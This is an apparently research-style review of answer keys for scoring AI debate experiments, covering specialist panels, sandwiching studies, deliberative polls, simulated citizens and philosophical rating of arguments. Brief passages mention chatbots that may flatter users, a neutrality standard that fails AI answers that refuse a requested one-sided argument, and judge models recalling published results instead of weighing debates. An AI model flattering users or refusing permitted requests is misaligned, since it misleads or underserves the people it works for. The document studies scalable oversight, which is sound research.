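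Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, though. A specialist who reasons in explicit steps can be worth listening to without years of feedback, because other people can check the steps. An ethicist might show that two of the hospital's rules contradict each other, and anyone on the ward could verify it. From 1954 onwards, the psychologist Paul Meehl and his successors found that simple mechanical rules often beat clinicians' unstructured judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues infer from this that expertise is most reliable when experts turn it into explicit procedures. A panel that publishes its reasons therefore makes a better answer key than one that only votes.

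By these tests, specialists' intuitions are most trustworthy where feedback is plentiful, but in those areas experimenters can usually get the ground truth without a panel. A specialist panel is therefore most useful when the answer to a question is slow or expensive to get but the members have learned the answers to many similar questions. For a policy question, researchers could use specialists to assess the factual claims on which the verdict depends and leave the trade-offs between values to another kind of panel.

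### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, specialists take part only at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with debunked studies and amateur opinions from social media. The participants may train the model, question it or use a method such as debate, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Once they are satisfied, doctors compare the resulting model with one trained under careful expert supervision. If it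 falls short, the researchers revise the method and try again. The researchers hope to find a method that works on the first attempt without any doctors, since future supervisors may have no human expert better than the model.

A debate scored by a specialist panel would follow the same plan, with the judge as the non-expert and the panel as the doctors. The judge should have no access to the panel, because a judge who could consult it would match it simply by taking its advice. It is hard to stop the debaters from passing on specialists' views. They have learned from the specialists' publications, so one of them can argue that most political scientists support the reform. If the judge defers to that claim, the verdict will match the panel's even if the judge weighed none of the arguments. Researchers could estimate this effect by forbidding debaters to mention expert opinion in some debates.

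Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the design that used existing answer labels instead of experts. Participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter dialogue assistant, but could not retrain it. Some answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from school, university and professional exams. Others answered questions from QuALITY about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too short to read the story properly.

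| | MMLU | QuALITY (timed) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either could alone, but still worse than the estimates for experts. These results come from only four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task but excluded one from each because they scored too well without help (84% and 89%). They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Supervisors of a real system would not have that help. The group's answers were right on 81% of the 84 exam questions where its combined confidence was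 as high as the scale allowed.

Participants reported that the model was less useful on questions that were more open to interpretation, because it invented details or relied on weak evidence. A sandwiching experiment also needs experts who are better than the model. AI models have since passed the 90% estimate for experts on MMLU, so those questions are no longer suitable. If the same happens in political science, a debate could produce better answers than the specialists, and an answer key written by specialists would mark those better answers wrong.

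### A debate experiment on disputed science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to a debate experiment scored by specialists. It compares debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Its labels come indirectly from scientific papers and reference articles, and many of its judges already distrusted mainstream science.

The COVID-19 study surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge read a claim, said whether it was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The judges could not read the scientific articles behind the claims.

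Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 4% to 10% across the two topics. On COVID-19, the gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (lower is better), fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

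Some of this advantage may arise because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The difference between mainstream and sceptical judges is also uncertain, since a test of whether debate changed the effect of prior beliefs gave a p-value of 0.13.

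The researchers also gave the AI systems search results to quote. In these results, reliable sources supported the true version of each claim and misinformation sources supported the false one, so a judge could have done well by noticing which side cited more respectable institutions. That is a sensible way for a layperson to choose between experts, but it tests the judge's trust in institutions as much as the quality of the arguments.

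*Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) provided the answer key for the COVID-19 claims. Eight graduate students, four in language technology and four in the life sciences, read paragraphs in which well-regarded news sites cited a scientific paper. From each paragraph they selected or wrote a claim that the paper's abstract supported, then wrote a second claim that contradicted it. The first counted as supported and the second as refuted. Reviewers checked the work repeatedly, but Wang and colleagues did not calculate agreement among the students, because each had written different claims.

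"True" in this dataset therefore means that a claim fits the abstract of one paper that a journalist chose to cite, which does not always match scientific consensus. One claim in the debate study was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19, which large trials have refuted. Another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure, a finding that a later study could overturn. The debate researchers screened out vague and outdated claims, but describe the rest as representing "varying levels of scientific consensus". A panel of virologists would probably confirm most of the labels, but nobody can say how many without asking one.

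The climate labels, from *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020), are weaker. The researchers collected claims from websites on both sides of the public argument, and climate scientists voted on which were clear enough to check, leaving 1,535. An algorithm then found five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, and an average of 2.4 annotators decided whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. A claim was labelled as supported if at least one sentence supported it and none refuted it.

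The annotators often disagreed about the sentences, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.334. Diggelmann and colleagues report that pairs of subject experts tended to agree more, but the two batches they cite as evidence had lower alphas, 0.28 and 0.11. Diggelmann and colleagues assigned overall labels solely to get a baseline score for a fact-checking program, and they write that "it is impossible to assign a final verdict" on a claim. The debate researchers nevertheless used 184 of these claims as true-or-false questions for AI judges. About 80% of the 184 were labeled "true", so a judge that answered "true" every time would have scored about 80%.

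The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people with strong prior beliefs on factual questions that have a reasonably reliable answer key. It did not cover what people should do about a pandemic or climate change, where a specialist's answer would depend partly on values.

### Turning experts' reasons into written standards

Forum AI has gone further than these researchers in building an answer key from specialists' judgement, though not for debate. The company sells evaluations of AI systems and has tested its method on AI answers to questions about the news. It first interviews senior experts about what makes an answer good, then writes their criteria down as standards, and finally builds an automated marker that applies the standards to new answers. (The company calls the marker a judge, but it does not hear debates.)

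Goldfarb and colleagues look for people whose work regularly exposes their conclusions to challenge. For the news project they recruited from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and universities, with a bipartisan advisory board. Candidates work through practice cases, some already scored and some ambiguous, and the company assesses how careful and disciplined their reasoning is, without requiring their answers to match its own. In Goldman's terms, this is evidence from credentials and arguments. The paper gives no record of how often the experts had been right, and it is hard to see what such a record would contain for a quality such as political neutrality.

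The interviews took several hundred hours across all the company's subjects. The experts discussed actual AI answers instead of abstract principles, and the interviewers asked them what they had noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small group of internal experts looked for patterns across the transcripts and drafted the standards, then revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. The neutrality standard is a flowchart that sorts each question by type, because a fair answer to a factual question differs from a fair answer to a request for a one-sided argument. An AI system passes the second type if it writes the requested argument and fails if it refuses.

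A different group of experts then used the standards to label AI answers. Two people labelled each item separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If they kept disagreeing about a standard, the company rewrote it. The finished labels became the answer key for building and testing the marker.

On the test items, the two experts had an alpha of 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and 0.69 when deciding whether a source was state-controlled. They reached 0.72 on neutrality, and 0.65 on whether a non-neutral answer leaned left, right or neither way. The last result fell just short of the company's minimum of 0.67.

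The company scored the marker with F1, which combines precision (the share of items the marker puts in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging in a category that the marker finds). The marker scored 0.81 on source type, 0.97 on state control, 0.86 on neutrality and 0.79 on political lean, where 1 is perfect. F1 and alpha are on different scales, but the neutrality result can be roughly converted. The marker matched the final label on 86% of answers, and about 62% of the answers were not neutral, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.70. By that estimate, the marker agreed with the final labels about as well as the two experts agreed with each other.

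High agreement on these tests shows that the standards are clear, but not that they are correct. Two people who follow the same flowchart can agree closely on a definition of neutrality that a third person rejects. Goldfarb and colleagues say they do not claim theirs is the only or best definition.

They also compared their marker, built with the coding agent Claude Code, with two built without expert guidance. For these, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each received a short task description and some unlabelled example answers, and each designed its own scale for the quality of sources.

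| Agreement with the experts | Expert-guided marker | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided marker did best on every measure, although even its ranking of whole answers matched the experts' only loosely. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model cannot recover expert standards by itself, but the comparison was uneven. The two unguided agents had to guess the experts' definition of a bad source, which includes commercial content, informal content and state-controlled outlets. They also had only one chance to revise their work. The experiment shows that a marker does better when its builders know the marking scheme.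 The company plans to study how much of the gain came from the written standards and how much from the labelled examples, which this experiment did not separate.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products. The same reasoning applies to Forum AI, which tested its own method and has a commercial interest in finding that expert-guided evaluation is necessary. Forum AI publishes its standards but keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train for them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily have other experts label the same items.

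### Whether another panel would agree

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth". They say they do not know whether a different panel of equally qualified experts would have produced materially different labels, and they plan to test this with more experts. Their agreement figures cannot settle the question, because both labellers used standards from the same interviews.

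Results from another company suggest that the differences could be large when the questions are more open. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, recruited 47 business experts through CVs and interviews and had them write 413 problems based on cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Two experts in the relevant field then graded and ranked six AI models' answers to each problem without knowing which model had written which. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

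The two experts' rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.34 for their overall preferences and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklists. Ignoring ties, they put any two answers in the same order about 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The checklists seem to have helped a little. A debate over which of two business strategies is better could easily get a different score depending on which expert supplied the reference answer.

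Individual disagreements matter less when scores are averaged. Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 problems were enough to rank the six models with statistical confidence. A noisy specialist panel could likewise be good enough to rank two debate procedures, though adding questions would not remove errors that the panel and the judges share.

The same study illustrates how experts can look better when they write their own answer key. The experts who wrote the problems and checklists also wrote model answers to 33 of the problems, and graders passed 92.4% of those answers. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, passed 56.9% of the full set. The experts had also revised each problem, about 30 times on average, until an AI model missed at least 40% of its checklist. That procedure selects for hard problems, and also for problems where the writer wanted something that another competent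 person might leave out. A fairer comparison would have a second group of experts answer the problems without seeing the checklists.

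## Deliberative polls as the answer key

Specialists have no special authority over trade-offs between values, and many policy questions turn on them. James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for questions on which every citizen's view should count but few citizens have had reason to study the options. Organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and other jurisdictions, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

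### From the first survey to the second

*Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the method. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members on the issue before inviting them to take part. Those who accept receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. Typically, an advisory board of people with a stake in the issue checks the document for balance and accuracy.

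The participants then meet, usually for a weekend. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, where trained moderators encourage quiet members, restrain talkative ones and make sure every major argument in the briefing comes up. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another, and everyone gathers between group sessions to hear the answers. At the end, the participants answer the original survey again, in confidence. Nobody asks them to reach a joint decision. Many polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, because events in the news could change opinions over the same weeks.

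*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 answered essentially the same survey without a briefing or discussions.

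Because the sample is random, Fishkin and Luskin believe the final answers show what the whole public would think after the same preparation. People who attended their earlier polls were older, better educated and more interested in the topic than people who stayed away, but the differences were small.

There is good evidence that participants learn. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. In general, the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. Discussion seems to matter too, since Fishkin and colleagues note that people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. But none of this proves that participants ended up closer to a right answer.

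The changes may not last. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, includes a question for students about why the participants in America in One Room ultimately went back to their old views. The organisers gave the final survey just before the participants left Dallas, when the arguments were fresh. That is probably the right time for an answer key, since participants return to their usual sources of news once they are home, but a later survey would show which opinions lasted.

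### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues used four of these polls to study whether chatbots influence people's views for better or worse. The polls covered taxes and benefits (2019, 523 participants), climate and energy (2021, 962), voting reform (2022, 582) and the design of AI chatbots (2023, 393 Americans). More than half of the 65 proposals came from the chatbot poll. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

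The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one to a group of related proposals and one of six AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout). Participants rated the proposals before and after chatting with the model. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for ten minutes on average. The others chatted about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a policy from the effect of using a chatbot. This mattered because many of the proposals were about chatbots.

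For each proposal, the researchers compared the average opinion change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for the three polls on American politics (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot poll (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant correlation (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the researchers conclude that discussing the policies caused the correlation in the main group. That is plausible, but the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the main group, so a correlation would have been harder to detect. The six models had similar effects.

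In the original polls, the standard deviation of the ratings fell by 0.13 on average, but after the chats it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and by 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users more than a political opponent would, though they did not test this.

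The researchers chose a procedural standard to avoid deciding which way opinions ought to move. People who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that balanced discussion among citizens is a fair way to change how much support it has. Hewitt and colleagues add that participants learn facts and hear views they would otherwise miss, and change their minds for reasons they accept. They acknowledge that someone still has to choose what goes into the briefing, and that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition that other cultures may not share.

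They also warn against training AI systems to match the polls. A chatbot could shift people's views in the same direction as a poll but by very different means, and comparing the results would not reveal the difference. It might also give people good information that the poll's participants lacked, and training would then penalize an improvement. The warning applies equally to rewarding debaters for verdicts that match a poll.

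Because DeliberationBench tested one-to-one chats, it is evidence about how chatbots influence opinion, not about whether debate works.

### Scoring by level or by shift

Researchers who staged AI debates on the proposals from a recent poll would have to choose between two answer keys. The level of support after deliberation shows whether the informed public favours a proposal. The direction of the shift in support, which DeliberationBench uses, shows whether deliberation made people favour it more or less.

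Suppose a deliberative poll asks whether a city should make its buses free, and average support falls from 7.5 out of 10 before deliberation to 6.2 after it. If the answer key uses the final level of support, a judge who picks the debater arguing for free buses is right, because 6.2 is above the midpoint. The same judge is wrong if the key uses the change in support, because deliberation lowered it.

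Real polls produce such cases. The Deliberative Democracy Lab lists nine proposals from a 2010 British poll on political reform, and support for four of them fell but stayed above half. Support for full disclosure of politicians' and officials' communications with lobbyists, for instance, fell from 89% to 59%. In a 2008 Hungarian poll, support for spending more on education, health care and pensions, even if taxes rose, grew from 26% to 34%, still a clear minority. The lab chose which results to display, so these may not be typical.

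On other questions the two keys agree. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a book by Fishkin, reports that the share of Republicans at America in One Room who supported forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%.

For a debate about whether to adopt a policy, the level is the natural choice because both concern the same question. But a judge can get credit for opinions held before the debate. If most people already like free buses, a judge who shares that view and ignores the debate will still match the level.

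The shift removes this advantage, but the judge has to rate the proposal before and after the debate, and has to start near where the public started. A judge who rises from 5 to 6 has moved towards the citizens' final answer of 6.2, but the citizens' rating fell to reach it.

Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring how far the judge's rating is from the citizens' final level, both before and after the debate. A judge who goes from 7.5 to 6.5 cuts the distance from 1.3 to 0.3. One who goes from 7.5 to 4 moves in the same direction as the citizens but overshoots, increasing the distance to 2.2. A judge could still do well by moving every rating towards the middle of the scale, where averages tend to lie, so the researchers should also calculate the score a judge would get by doing only that.

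Small shifts make a poor answer key because they could be due to chance. If the changes in 500 citizens' ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change has a standard error of about 0.13. A fall of 1.3 is far too large to be due to chance, but a fall of 0.1 could easily be. Fishkin and Luskin report a statistically significant average change on well over half of the policy questions in their polls. Researchers using the shift should drop the questions without a significant change, just as those using the final level should drop proposals that end up very close to 5.

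Being surveyed twice can also change people's opinions, even without deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two large online deliberative polls on the metaverse and generative AI, which randomly assigned some people to a control group that only answered the surveys. Opinions in the control groups consistently converged between the two surveys, while deliberators' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others. Some of the narrowing that Hewitt and colleagues found in the original polls may therefore have come from asking people twice. A careful answer key would use the deliberators' change minus the control group's.

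### Whether discussion makes people more extreme

Both keys assume that deliberation improves opinions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a reason to doubt this in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). He drew on experiments showing that members of a group tend to leave a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. People who tentatively favour gun control, for example, are likely to favour it strongly after talking to each other. One cause is that most of the arguments they hear support the side most of them already prefer. Another is that people adjust their positions to keep the good opinion of others.

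If deliberative polls worked like this, support for free buses would rise from 7.5 whatever the merits of the idea. The shift would reflect only people's initial leaning, and the final level of support would exaggerate ordinary public opinion.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the effect with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

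Sunstein also examined Fishkin's early polls and found evidence both for and against his theory of group polarisation. In England, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison would prevent crime effectively fell from 57% to 38%, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In an American poll, support for increasing legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%, as the theory predicts. But support for making divorce harder also rose, from 36% to 57%, whereas the theory predicts that a minority view will lose support. Sunstein thought that much of the data fitted his theory, but he conceded that Fishkin's groups do not polarise systematically and attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials on each issue (Sunstein, 2000).

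Fishkin and Luskin reply that deliberative polls differ from the mock juries in which researchers have found polarisation. The briefing and the moderators supply arguments for both sides, whichever way a group leans. Participants don't have to reach a verdict, and the final survey is confidential, so they have less reason to go along with the others. In the weeks before one Danish poll, supporters and opponents of the euro each learned mainly the facts that suited their side. They then learned more of the other side's facts during the weekend of the event.

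The groups are also mixed, unlike those in Colorado. At America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. Among other criteria, at least 15% of Democrats had to start at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26.

The largest test is *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, including Fishkin. It examined 2,601 cases of a small group discussing an issue, drawn from 21 polls. The group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale in 45.4% of cases. Overall, the averages moved towards the middle by about 2% of the scale. Random error in the first survey could produce some of this movement, because a group that scores as extreme by chance will tend to score closer to the middle the next time. Individual participants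 changed their views by about a fifth of the scale on average.

This is strong evidence against group polarisation as a general law of deliberative polls. It is weaker evidence that people moved in the right direction, since random drift would also make opinions more extreme about half the time. Luskin and colleagues say that deliberation should bring people closer to the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and thought, but accept that nobody can observe those attitudes.

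Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence that participants weigh what they hear. If discussion only strengthened existing leanings, people would stay in roughly the same order, from most opposed to most in favour. That order changed more among participants than in the control groups on 97% of questions in one poll and 93% in another. In a third poll, held with American colleges, groups moved further towards a proposal when their members had voiced more support for it, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well. That poll had no control group, so the cause is uncertain, but if the arguments voiced in a group do affect its result, a reliable answer key needs many discussion groups.

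A deliberative poll also needs a fair briefing. If balanced materials are what prevents polarisation, the people who decide what counts as balanced have a large influence on the answer. Sunstein recognised that choosing which views to include requires some judgement about the issue itself, but he argued that people often know which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. Researchers could measure the briefing's influence by having two teams each write one and giving the two versions to different groups. Fishkin and Luskin list the effect of the briefing among the questions they had yet to answer.

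### Language models in place of citizens

A deliberative poll is expensive, and few past polls are recent enough to reuse. Giving language models the profiles of citizens and letting them deliberate would be cheaper, but *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models and found that it did not reproduce real opinion.

The study began with 640 fictional Korean profiles and eight policy questions from national surveys. Answers from its main model, GPT-6-sol, differed from those of real people in the same demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about helping parents combine work and family, every simulated citizen chose the same side, but only 61% of real people chose it. The simulation matched the survey on which of two groups favoured a position more in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

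The researchers then had the simulated citizens debate in groups of six for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed sides, and two other AI models judged the exchanges respectful and increasingly responsive. But in five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion when each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements. Much of the change therefore did not depend on seeing what others said.

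Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
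|---|---|---|---|
| Real citizens | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Simulated citizens, range across six models | 29% to 89% | 34% to 63% | 31% to 49% |

The real citizens favoured resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended up favouring a halt. Anyone using one of those panels as a level-based answer key would have marked the real citizens' conclusion wrong. The simulated results came closer to the real ones when the researchers told each simulated citizen how its real counterpart had first answered, but mostly because the models then stayed on the side they had been given.

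The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real three-day session, which had expert presentations and moderators, so a fuller simulation might do better. But it would not fix the models' starting opinions, which differed significantly from the real panel's for five of the six models. Even a simulation that matched past polls would probably share errors with an AI judge on new questions. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to find arguments for people to consider. Organisers of a real poll could use them to look for gaps in the briefing.

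All six models correctly named the real panel's decision when the researchers asked them directly. The simulation was still inaccurate, but this recall is a problem for anyone who scores AI debates against published polls, because a judge model might recall the result instead of weighing the arguments. Researchers could prevent this by running a new poll and keeping its results private until the debates are over.

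## Groups given long reflection as the answer key

Participants in a deliberative poll usually have a weekend to study a question. Members of an extended-reflection group would have weeks, but they need not be specialists or a cross-section of the public, so there has to be another reason to trust their answer. The usual philosophical argument is that the right answer to a question of value is the one people would give after ideal reflection, and that a group that reflects for a long time comes closer to it.

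### Competent judges and ideal observers

The philosopher John Rawls developed one version of this idea in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to test moral principles against the judgements of sensible people, roughly as scientists test theories against observations, so he had to say whose judgements count. In his account, a competent judge has at least average intelligence, knows ordinary facts, weighs reasons with an open mind, allows for their own prejudices and can imagine what is at stake for everyone involved. Rawls said that competence must not depend on which moral principles a person accepts, because that would make the test circular.

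He also counted only a competent judge's considered judgements, meaning those the judge makes after looking into the facts and hearing all sides, with nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The judge must feel sure of the judgement and reach it without consciously applying a moral theory, and other competent judges must tend to agree.

That last condition is a problem for an answer key to contested questions, because competent judges disagree on those questions. Rawls proposed starting with the cases where judges agree, finding principles that fit those cases, and then checking whether the same principles settle the disputed cases in a way the judges can accept. A group discussing the hospital with one free ventilator might first agree that the hospital should not sell it to the highest bidder or take it from a patient who is recovering. They would then look for a principle that explains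 both answers, and ask what it implies about the choice between the patient who arrived first and the patient who is more likely to survive.

A year later, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth described a judge without human limits. This ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth held that calling an act right means that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. On this view, a real panel is a way to estimate how this hypothetical observer would react.

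Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the state a person reaches when their judgements about particular cases fit their general principles and no further argument would make them change either. To get there, they look for conflicts between the two and revise whichever they are less sure of. Rawls later distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which people only make their existing views consistent, from a wide one, in which they have also considered rival theories and the arguments for them. An extended-reflection group should aim for the wide kind, which is one reason it needs so much time.

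Irving and Askell use reflective equilibrium to define an AI system's alignment with human values. An aligned system would give the answer people would give if they had unlimited time and knowledge and no biases. This definition is closer to Firth's ideal observer than to Rawls's equilibrium, because it removes people's limits but includes little about fitting principles to cases.

Irving and Askell then present AI debate as a way to approximate this ideal. An extended-reflection group is another way, so of the three kinds of panel it is the closest to what debate is meant to achieve. But if the group and the debate disagree, either could be further from the ideal.

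### Whether everyone would end up in the same place

The definition gives one right answer only if everyone who reflected well enough would agree, and there is reason to doubt they would. Suppose two members of the group each believe that a hospital should treat people in order of arrival and that it should save as many lives as it can. They see from the ventilator case that these beliefs conflict. One has just read the arguments for equal treatment and decides that it sometimes matters more than saving lives, while the other has just read the arguments for saving lives and decides the reverse. Both now have consistent beliefs and a reply to the other's favourite argument, so neither has an obvious reason to keep revising. They reached different conclusions from the same starting beliefs because they read the arguments in a different order.

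People who start with different beliefs may be even less likely to reach the same view. Rawls asked whether everyone's equilibrium would be the same and left the question open. In Firth's account, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so if two ideal observers reacted differently to an act, it would be neither right nor wrong. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that people who make their beliefs coherent may only be rearranging their prejudices. Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium must also fit with psychology, economics and rival moral theories, which makes it harder to keep a prejudice. Several incompatible sets of beliefs might still pass that test.

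Irving and Askell accept much of this. They expect people and cultures to still disagree at reflective equilibrium, and they mention research that traces political differences to how people weigh basic moral considerations. They also doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, citing the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that removing a person's errors would reveal a perfectly rational agent. If he is right, "the answer without the biases" may depend on which habits of thought count as biases.

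No real group is ideal, and researchers cannot check how close a group comes because nobody has the ideal answer to compare with the group's. Researchers can observe how much people change their answers when they have more time, whether those answers become more alike, and what reasons people give for the changes.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of philosophical critiques on the idea that people can agree about arguments even when they cannot agree about conclusions. They study what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible ground truth or accepted method of resolution, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. For example, nobody can show that utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people on both sides can agree that an objection about infinite populations is irrelevant if the theory's defender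 has limited the claim to finite ones.

One of their examples is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters scored it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on these scores even if they disagreed about how facts relate to values. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

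Raters can also agree that an argument has moderate force. Under approval voting, voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. One text in the dataset defends the system on the grounds that it lets people vote honestly without thinking about strategy. One critique of this text is that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally still has to work out whether supporting the second could make the first lose. Four raters scored this critique between 0.27 and 0.35 overall, which a supporter of approval voting could accept without giving up the system.

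Cooper and colleagues admit that they cannot justify their thesis theoretically. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates but widely agree on which arguments matter, and that textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

### The rating test

To find out how well raters agree, they chose 52 critiques of 19 texts at random from the dataset. Four people rated all 52, and two others rated the first 43 and the first 23. Each person worked without seeing the others' ratings. They then spent roughly seven to eight hours in two meetings, and some further time in writing, discussing their differences and updating their scores. They had instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed, but only for reasons to do with the argument itself. (A later section deals with the pressure to conform.)

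Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings. Half of this distance is the gap in the overall score, and the other half combines the gaps on particular qualities such as clarity and correctness. A distance of 0 means the person's ratings match the average.

| Ratings of the 52 critiques | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
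| First ratings, range across raters | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings, range across raters | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after checking them alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The raters moved closer together, but discussion may not have been the main reason. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her own ratings, and this alone cut her distance from the final average by more than a third, leaving it slightly above the range for everyone's final ratings. She had AI models' ratings to compare with, but thought they helped much less than rechecking did. A panel organiser could ask every member for a second private answer before the first meeting. This takes much less work than a discussion, and members can't conform to answers they haven't seen.

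The final distances look slightly better than they are because each rater's own scores count toward the average. With four raters, each rater's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than from the average of all four.

Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of the text or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Others came from mistakes in estimating what share of a critique's claims were true, and these were easy to resolve. After discussion, the scores on most of the disputed critiques were within 0.3 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a loose standard, since one rater could still think a critique moderately weak and another think it moderately strong.

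Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. The critique was that a person born without legs is just as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Raters differed on how compelling this comparison was, and their overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78. The third concerned a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal's author had already accounted for that objection.

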